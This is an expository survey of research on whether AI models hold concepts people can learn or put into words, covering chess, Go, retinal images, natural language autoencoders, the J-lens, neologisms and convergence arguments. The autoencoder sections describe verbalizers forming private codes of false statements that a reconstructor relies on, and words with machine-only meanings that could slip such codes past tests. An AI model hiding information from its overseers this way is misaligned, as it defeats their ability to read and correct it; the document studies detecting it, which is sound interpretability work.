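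The researchers began with images showing which parts of a photograph influenced the network, and with photographs altered to shift its prediction toward male or female. From these they wrote 14 hypotheses, such as "the edge of the optic disc is sharper in males". Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up on another 400. In male eyes the blood vessels are longer in total, with more branches and more branching points, and they cover more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is also darker in males.

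The learners were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and the learners then practised on 50 pairs of photographs, choosing the male eye and finding out whether they were right. This training took about 15 minutes, and the learners took a test of 100 pairs without feedback before and after it. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% among the ophthalmologists and from 52.0% to 66.2% among the non-experts. Guessing would give 50%.

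Delavari and colleagues taught people with both descriptions and examples, so their study doesn't test learning from examples alone. Still, the descriptions may not account for everything people learned. In the 400 photographs, the five measurements differed between the sexes by only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements were normally distributed and independent, combining them perfectly would identify the male eye in about 65% of pairs. They are not independent, since three of them describe the same network of vessels. People who did slightly better than 65% may have learned something from the practice pairs that the descriptions left out, unless the test pairs were easier than average. Comparing people given only the descriptions with people given only the practice pairs would show how much each contributes, but the study had neither group, nor an untaught group.

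The network's AUROC on photographs from the same hospital service was 0.73, so it would choose correctly in 73% of such pairs. On a second collection it was 0.66. The researchers suggest that people may have adopted all the knowledge they drew from the network. Equal accuracy can't establish that, because people and the network could be right about different eyes for different reasons. Verifying a cue in new photographs shows that the cue is real, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

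An earlier network reached an AUROC of 0.97 after training on about 1.8 million images, compared with about 3,300 for this one. These learners therefore still miss most of the information about sex in a retinal photograph. Some of it could lie in equally simple cues that nobody has looked for yet. The rest could depend on so many faint differences at once that people could not learn to use it, even with years of practice.

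Expertise made no difference here, although the chess researchers had assumed that only top players could follow. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job reputed to take years to learn. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, they quickly did as well as the professionals. The difficulty had been finding that feature, so a concept that people seem able to learn only from long experience may have a short description that nobody has written down.

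### Go players after AlphaGo

The game of Go provides a far larger sample of people learning from a superhuman program, though not in an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and free programs of superhuman strength followed in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used one such program, KataGo, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if the player had made KataGo's choice.

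The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 percentage points.

Professionals could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* similarly hypothesises that people copy the programs' solutions and keep them in circulation. Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain all of the improvement, because quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is unique, and among replies to an opponent who had just deviated from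 the program's recommended moves.

These tests rule out memorising whole games, but not more flexible copying. Go players learn many standard sequences for one corner of the board, and a player can use a corner sequence copied from a program at move 30 of an otherwise new game. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. A player who understands why a sequence works can make the same moves as one who has only learned when to use it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to set positions in which the idea still applies but the familiar sequence fails, because tournament records contain such positions only by chance.

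There is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The information players could see also seems to have mattered. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that play improved after October 2017, when open-source programs let players see how the program evaluated each move and what it would do next. AlphaGo's published games, which showed only the moves, had brought no meaningful improvement. Examples that show only the moves may teach little, and the grandmasters in the chess study did see whole continuations. But the open-source programs also gave players as many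 examples as they liked, from any position, so the number of examples could explain the improvement instead.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension, which is harder to copy move by move. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, then combined these estimates into one number for the whole board. Professionals since 2016 have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, close to the level of the program Leela Zero. Their moves have not become more like those of engines on simpler measures, such as the distance between consecutive moves.

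This looks more like a change in how professionals think about the game, but copied openings could also lead to more tangled positions later. Cerioli and colleagues find that tension was steady from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. They note that early search-based programs appeared at about that time, but those programs were not superhuman, so at least part of the trend probably has a cause other than superhuman AI.

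### Learners further from the frontier

Schut and colleagues drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can be taught what lies just beyond what they can do alone. They chose leading grandmasters as participants because these are the people closest to AlphaZero in chess skill. The teachability filter narrowed the gap further by keeping only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from a small set of positions. Much of the 97.6% it discarded may have been noise or specific to one position, but it would probably also have discarded any concept that requires learning several other new concepts first. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

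In Go, the best human players remain much weaker than the best programs after years of study. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human Elo ratings below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player 1,285 points weaker would win about one game in 1,600. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement in professional play levelled off in less than two years. But the gap in strength doesn't measure a gap in concepts, because a program also wins by calculating more variations than a person can, so a professional could in principle share all its concepts and still lose.

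Some evidence suggests that the concepts differ as well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, or familiar ones in a form the test could not detect. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by teaching players concepts from progressively deeper layers and checking whether they get harder to learn.

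If players failed to learn a concept, the teaching method might be the reason. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A long course might also teach what a dozen puzzles can't, by starting with concepts that AlphaZero learned early and working towards the later ones. Another obstacle outside games is that the model may be wrong, and learners usually can't test an unfamiliar idea as chess players can, by trying it and seeing who wins.

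## Putting a language model's internal states into words, old and new

AlphaZero cannot explain its moves, so Schut and colleagues had to teach its concepts with puzzles. A language model learns from human text and produces text, so researchers can experiment more directly by putting its internal states into words and measuring how much is lost. Pierucci and colleagues point to two methods from 2026 that could show how much of a model's internal organisation language can express. One describes a model's activations in English and tries to rebuild them from the description. The other identifies the activity that is ready to be put into words. A third line of research adds new words to the model's vocabulary.

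### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Automated interpretation usually describes one SAE feature at a time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation at one token, without a list of features. Slava Chalnev and a team at the AI company Anthropic each invented the method independently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's version.

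1. Take the activations h of one token from a middle or late layer of the model under study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better estimate.

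The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly.

The researchers first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to a given token. This step alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, so the descriptions lost 20% to 40% of the variance.

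That loss may be larger or smaller than the share of the model's content that words cannot express. It could be too large because the verbalizer may omit content that words could express, the reconstructor may misinterpret the description, and 500 tokens may be too few. The score was also still rising slowly with more training. The loss could be too small if the description conveys information to the reconstructor in some way other than its ordinary meaning.

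At least some of a description's ordinary meaning affects what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model was going to use. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

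### Why a good score does not show that people understand

Suppose a verbalizer writes "the text mentions a king" whenever a passage is about tax law, and the reconstructor has learned to interpret that sentence as tax law. The score would be excellent, but the description would mislead a human reader. The training doesn't rule out such a private code, because the reward depends only on the reconstruction. In Anthropic's early experiments without the Claude-written summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores went up.

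Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information does not depend on exact wording or order. However, these tests would miss a code that consists of false statements, because a false statement such as "the text mentions a king" keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased, moved or translated.

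False statements are common in the descriptions. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests the reconstructor relies more on the true ones. But the difference was noisy, and false statements related to the topic mattered more than unrelated false ones.

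Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims more directly by replacing one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. On a publicly released NLA for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (a different scale from Anthropic's), but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when replaced.

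That 2% is a lower bound, because in a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims as often, the true figure is still only about 8%. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the gist. Most of the specific facts were hard to find in the activations, so the verbalizer was probably filling in details that suited the topic.

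Dingeto found private codes in a simpler setting, where small models read stories and market scenes built from templates, so that every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor depended on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. One code used the description of an item that the model had not yet read about. These results show that ordinary training can produce codes, but not that the NLAs for Claude or Qwen contain them.

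Chalnev's results show the same gap between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

A verbalizer might also infer the text the model has been reading and describe that instead of what the model has made of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copied phrases, but many of the passages are too long for the descriptions to copy in full. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so the verbalizers did more than copy, although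 they may have guessed the word from the hints.

A test with human readers would show more directly whether people get the same meaning. Readers could use a description to predict what the model will do next, and researchers could check whether changing one claim in it alters the readers' predictions and the reconstruction in the same way. Two findings give some reason to expect a mismatch. During training, Anthropic's descriptions became steadily less well written while their scores rose. Rewriting them to remove contradictions also lowered the scores substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because the rewriting removes information, but a human reader interpreting a contradictory description would probably discard much of the same information.

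### Activity that is ready to become words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that makes the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't need a second model to write descriptions.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in a token's activations would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged these Jacobians over 1,000 passages to get a matrix J. The averaging removes effects that an activation has only in a particular sentence and keeps its general effect. The model already has a matrix W that converts its final layer into a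 score for every token in its vocabulary. Computing W · J · h for an activation h, with a rescaling step before W is applied, ranks tokens by how strongly h tends to make the model output them.

Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in activation space. Suppose, for example, that the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1). With activations (5, 1), "spider" ranks first, and swapping the two numbers makes "ant" rank first. In the real experiment, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens output although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped in "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

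Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers define the J-space as everything that can be built by adding a small number of J-lens directions in positive amounts. They measured how much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity the J-space covers.

- At most 10% of the variance in the model's activations lies in the J-space, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.
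- For the activity associated with a single concept, such as the one the model is about to discuss, the median is 6% to 7%.
- At most about 15% of SAE features line up with the J-space, not counting those that just trigger the next word.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the activity for one item with the activity for another. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside it at the same strength. Variance is therefore a poor measure of importance. This applies to the NLA scores too, so the missing 20% to 40% could be trivial or contain something crucial.

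People may still be able to describe the other 90% or more of the activity in words. Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE features outside the J-space mostly track syntax and bookkeeping. Their examples include the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. They describe such features as having no nameable concept, yet a short phrase is enough to describe each of these examples. The J-space shows which words the model is ready to output, and people can often describe features outside it.

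Information can also move into the J-space when a task requires it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions in the passage. Changing those numbers in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but a similar change did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently tracks line length in both cases, but puts it in a reportable form only when asked about it.

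The J-lens also misses words that the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. For example, it shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extended version with about 12,700 whole words, which finds the full word. Another version writes ten short phrases for each activation and accounts for 31% of the variance in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. That figure was calculated after rescaling the activations, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%, but it suggests that the share of variance words can explain depends heavily on how many words are allowed.

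Some J-lens readings make no sense to the researchers. They may be noise, concepts that have no single-token name, or something real that people fail to recognise. Unlabelled SAE features may be much the same things, and both need the same kinds of test.

### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

If existing words fit a model's concepts badly, researchers can make new ones. In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, to teach human concepts to machines and to let people refer to machines' concepts. A good neologism, such as "doomscroll", is general enough to use often but specific enough to tell a listener something.

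They tried this with three words. The first stood for a human constraint on answer length and let them control how long the model's answers were. The second stood for a human idea of diversity and produced more varied answers. The third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and using it in prompts helped show what kinds of answer the model rated highly.

The method adds one token to the vocabulary and changes nothing else in the model. A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B.

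1. Add a new token and give it the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.
2. Add a request to each of 700 questions, such as "Give me a [new word] answer". Pair the question with answers that show the concept and with the model's ordinary answers, which don't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the answers with the concept become more likely and the ordinary ones less likely. Keep every other number in the model frozen.

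Because the rest of the model stays frozen, the new word can only elicit behaviour that the model was already capable of. When a prompt doesn't include the word, the model behaves as it did before the word was added.

The table shows results on 100 new questions. The percentages show how far each kind of request moved the model's answers from its usual ones (0%) toward the training examples (100%). The last two columns are for existing words that the model gave to explain the new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

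| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
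| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new word for one-sentence answers cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to about 2. The word for long answers was the only one that clearly fell short. It raised the average from 778 words to about 1,040, while the examples averaged 1,512. On Gemma, putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word worked much less well.

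The researchers also trained three words together, one each for shorter answers, answers with numbers, and answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. The third is the most interesting here because nobody knows exactly what makes Gemini assign an answer a higher probability. The researchers could combine the words to ask for some of the three qualities without the others. Examples in the prompt generally failed to control the probability.

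### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to explain its new words in English, although its training had included no definitions of them. For the word trained on wrong answers, one explanation described incomplete or meaningless answers, with cut-off sentences, missing words or random characters. Gemma could have made up an explanation like this, so the researchers tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The explanation passed if it changed the answers in the same way as the word did.

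The average of 83% for long descriptions is impressive, but it includes two scores well above 100%, which offset weaker ones. Capping scores at 100% would lower the average to 78%. The test measures only one property of the answers, so a description can pass it and still be inaccurate, and a score above 100% can be a warning of this. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning that it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples. A request for random characters would also produce very wrong answers, but not the kind of mistakes in the examples.

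The test also turned up words that work for machines but make little sense to people, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms. In an early, informal experiment, they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They assumed this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and told the user to repeat. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, cutting the median length from 37 sentences to 4.

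"Lack" is only a partial synonym, since it closed about 65% of the gap in length, while the new word closed 98%. It may still capture something that the obvious description misses. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. But almost any odd word in that position might make a model answer more briefly. Comparing "lack" with random nouns would help to distinguish between these explanations.

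Machine-only synonyms make private codes harder to detect. Dingeto's test replaces one reconstructor with another, which exposes a code that only the original pair shares. But Gemini responds to "lack" as Gemma does, though nobody trained it to. If an English word has the same unusual meaning for several models, a description that uses it could pass this test and still mislead a person. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so it would be useful to know whether "lack" also works on models from other companies.

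### Whether a new word helps people understand

A new token makes a concept easy to use, but its embedding is a list of numbers that means nothing to a person. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. In the follow-up study, people could already describe all seven concepts in the table before training began. The results therefore show that a new word can teach a model a human concept, which is easier than teaching people a model's concept.

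A harder test would start with an SAE feature that nobody can describe. Researchers could collect texts that strongly activate the feature, train a new word that makes the model produce similar texts, and ask the model to explain the word. They could then check whether the model, given only the explanation, writes new texts that activate the feature. If the new word did this reliably and no explanation worked nearly as well, the feature would be a good candidate for an untranslatable concept, although the model might just be bad at explaining itself.

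Critics also argue that a long enough description in existing words can do the same job as a new word. The table supports this for simple concepts. Long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, while single existing words did much worse. English seems able to express most of these concepts, though not always in one word.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that people need short words to think and talk efficiently. Without "house", we would have to say "a building for living in" every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that some concepts can't be explained in existing language. A failed explanation may also be weak evidence that language is the problem. Gemma's description of the frequent use of "like" closed only 32% of the gap, though people can state that concept in a few words.

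### Models that do not produce words

All of these methods depend on the model's ability to use language. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, which can already write English. The protein model ESM-2 can only output amino acids, so a copy of it could not write descriptions. Researchers could train a separate language model to describe ESM-2's activations, but it would need initial descriptions to learn from. If those came from databases or automated interpretation, they would favour concepts that already have names.

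A J-lens for ESM-2 would have the same limitation, because it would rank amino acids rather than words such as "binding site". A new token might help control a model that generates proteins, but nobody could ask that model what the token means.

A language model that has learned some biology is a more promising subject. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens showed words for what the protein does. RumiFold, the chat model that Lu and colleagues trained on protein structure and function, would be a natural model to test the same way. Success would show that words can capture what a language model has learned about proteins, but ESM-2 may represent proteins quite differently.

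Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may have a special place in language models because these models produce only words. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual equivalent of the J-space, whose contents couldn't be described compactly in words. There is weak evidence for this in the speech generator CosyVoice3, whose audio features were harder to label than its text features. A better test would compare one model's J-space before and after it learns to generate images.

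## Arguments about concepts that humans could not express

Failing to put a feature into words doesn't show that the concept is inexpressible. Several writers have therefore looked for general reasons to expect that models do, or do not, contain concepts that humans could not express.

### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outnumber possible descriptions.

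1. At any point in a network, the internal state is a list of activations. Let Z be the set of all possible states.
2. Every property of these states picks out a subset of Z, namely the states that have the property.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols. One could write all such strings in a numbered list, shortest first, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers.
4. If Z is infinite, it has more subsets than there are whole numbers.
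5. Some properties therefore have no description.

Step 4 follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor. Given any numbered list of subsets, we can also number some of the states and build a new subset that contains state 1 exactly when subset 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when subset 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new subset differs from every subset on the list, so no numbered list can contain every subset.

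The proof is valid but shows very little about neural networks. The height of the mercury in a thermometer also varies continuously, so it too has more properties than anyone could describe, yet people understand thermometers. The properties no one can describe are arbitrary sets of heights that play no part in how a thermometer works. Pierucci and colleagues accept the same point about networks. They call an internal structure a representation only if it tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation, which excludes arbitrary sets of states.

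Every feature of a real network has a finite description. In the small version of ESM-2, for example, each state is a list of 320 activations, x₁ to x₃₂₀. If an SAE sets only negative scores to zero, a feature is active whenever e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e₃₂₀x₃₂₀ + b is above zero, so the 321 numbers e₁ to e₃₂₀ and b specify exactly which states activate it. Together with the model's roughly 8 million weights, they also specify which proteins activate it.

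Pierucci and colleagues give a second version of the argument that applies to real computers, which store numbers with limited precision and so have finitely many states. With N states there are 2ᴺ possible properties, and most of them take about N bits to describe, one yes-or-no answer per state. If each of the 320 activations takes 16 bits, N is 2⁵¹²⁰, a number with 1,542 digits, so nobody could ever write down most of these properties. But describing the ESM-2 feature takes only about 128 million bits for the model's weights and about 5,000 more for the feature's own 321 numbers. The features that networks compute are therefore all among the tiny minority of properties with comparatively short descriptions.

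A description of 128 million bits is still useless to someone who wants to understand the feature. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, its roughly 150,000 connections, and every step of the calculation from her data to the score. She still has no idea why the bank turned her down. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of how the system works. For people to understand a feature, it needs a description short and familiar enough for them to use, and counting can't establish whether one exists.

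Pierucci and colleagues also appeal to theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. These theorems don't limit networks to distinctions that people understand, which removes one possible reason to think untranslatable concepts can't exist. But a network that used only human concepts would be equally consistent with the theorems. What a network learns depends on its training, and language models train mostly on text that people wrote.

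### The argument from sampling

Pierucci and colleagues ask why interpretability researchers keep reporting familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth when a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They argue that the search is biased, because many methods need a human label to begin with, and those that don't usually count as successful only if someone can label the result. Barez and colleagues agree that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

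This bias could hide many unfamiliar features. Suppose a model uses 1,000 features, and a method finds 90% of those with a familiar meaning but only 5% of the rest. If 300 features are familiar, the method finds 270 of them and 35 others, so 89% of its findings are familiar. If 900 are familiar, it finds 810 of them and 5 others, so the share is 99%. The published results would look reassuring in both cases. To work out the true share of familiar features, researchers would need to know how often their methods miss unfamiliar ones, which nobody knows.

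This is a good reason not to treat the familiar findings as complete, but it isn't evidence that untranslatable concepts exist. The starting observation also fits language models better than other kinds. Database matching left more than 80% of the features in the protein model ESM-2 unlabelled, so protein researchers already have many features that look unfamiliar, but not the follow-up work to show which ones have an ordinary explanation.

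To survey a model's concepts more fairly, researchers could extract them without using labels, then ask people to interpret a representative sample. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

1. For each model, they measured how similar its activations were for every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects.
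2. They broke this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same ones.
3. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.
4. They showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The raters said whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both, or neither.

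Of the dimensions that models shared least, 78% were rated "neither", compared with 4% of those they shared most. Removing a dimension specific to one model damaged the reconstruction of that model's similarity table about as much, on average, as removing a widely shared one.

So a search that doesn't depend on labels can find many dimensions that people fail to interpret, as we would expect from the sampling argument. But "neither" only means that online raters saw no common theme in 64 pictures. Some of these dimensions may mix several ordinary patterns, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features stored in superposition.

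### Criteria for a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose that a candidate for an untranslatable concept should meet three criteria:

- researchers can identify the internal structure reliably across a defined set of contexts
- intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour
- the available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself is stable

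A feature is a stronger candidate for a concept that humans could not express if its effects are specific, other methods find a related structure, and repeated attempts to describe it produce different labels while its activations and effects stay the same.

The obscure dimensions in the vision models don't yet qualify as concepts that humans could not express. Repeated runs of the analysis on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, but a median doesn't show whether the least-shared dimensions are as stable as the rest. The obscure dimensions contribute to the similarity table, but that doesn't show that the model's output depends on them. No specialist has made a sustained attempt to describe them.

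None of the studies described so far shows that any one feature meets all three criteria. Feature 4616 in the forecasting model Chronos has a large apparent effect and no label, but the attempt to name that model's features used only ten properties. Some Boltz-1 features have a clear biological meaning but no match when researchers retrain the SAE. The chess concepts from AlphaZero were hard to describe, yet grandmasters appear to have learned some of them, and Hewitt and colleagues call them "alien, but learnable". Humans could therefore still learn a concept that meets all three criteria, so the criteria can only identify candidates for concepts that humans could not express.

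Whether a feature meets the requirement that interpretation fail also depends on how good the available methods are. Most GPT-2 neurons would have met it in 2023, given how poorly GPT-4's explanations of them scored. As a control, researchers could test the same describer on features known to track complicated but familiar concepts, such as the fourth note of the major scale. If it failed on those as well, its failure on the candidate feature would be weak evidence that humans could not express the concept.

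### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call untranslatable concepts "alien concepts" and conjecture that advanced neural networks have few or none that are vital to their behaviour. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important about how such a network behaves, given enough time and aids such as external memory, while the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

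Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They argue that interpretability can't succeed unless it is true, which is a reason to test it but not to believe it. Still, their paper contains two ideas that could support the conjecture.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the first argument from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, similarly, any mind above some threshold can understand whatever another mind understands. But running a program is different from understanding it. Lucie could in principle work out her own credit score with a pencil and paper. At ten seconds each, the multiplications for the network's 150,000 connections would take her about 17 days without sleep, and she would get the same score without learning the reason for it. Optimists would need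 a theory of when one mind can understand another, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work.

The other argument is based on compression. A model that handles new cases well must have learned regularities, and a regularity can be described more briefly than by listing its instances, just as one equation can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A feature that helps a model generalise therefore can't be as patternless as the arbitrary sets in Cantor's proof. This argument is the better of the two, but it doesn't limit how long the description may be. A regularity might shorten a list of a trillion cases to a rule of a million words. Even a short description may be hard to understand, just as a zip file is shorter than the original document but harder to read.

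The claim that existing words can express any concept, given a long enough description, is trivially true if a printout of the model's weights counts as a description. Researchers could test whether descriptions short enough to use also work by giving people descriptions of a feature in 10, 100 and 1,000 words and measuring how well they predict when the feature is active. If accuracy keeps rising with length, the concept can probably be expressed, but only at length. If accuracy levels off far below a perfect score, no matter who writes the descriptions or which group reads them, the feature is a serious candidate for a concept that human language cannot express.

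The difference between the strong and weak forms matters for safety. If people understood the reasons for 99.9% of an AI agent's actions, the weak form would hold, but the other 0.1% could include every action that does serious harm. Both forms are hard to refute, because optimists can always blame a failure on too little time or effort. The most useful evidence may be a record of how often features that every describer had failed to explain later get a description that passes the tests.

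### Whether models converge on the same concepts

There may also be only one good way to represent the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. If human concepts also follow the structure of reality, capable models should end up with concepts that people have or could learn.

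Part of the evidence was that the representations of vision and language models seemed to become more alike as the models improved. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size inflates these similarity scores in two ways. Wider models produce longer lists of activations, which look more alike by chance. Deeper models also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

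To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the data so that images and captions no longer matched, recalculating the similarity score each time. They used a high value from these shuffled scores, τ, as the new zero. A raw score s becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, if the raw score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One measure compares the overall layout of the images in the vision model with that of their captions in the language model. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model have captions among the ten nearest to that image's caption in the language model. Its correlation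 stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to one another, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, but find little evidence that models converge on the overall layout.

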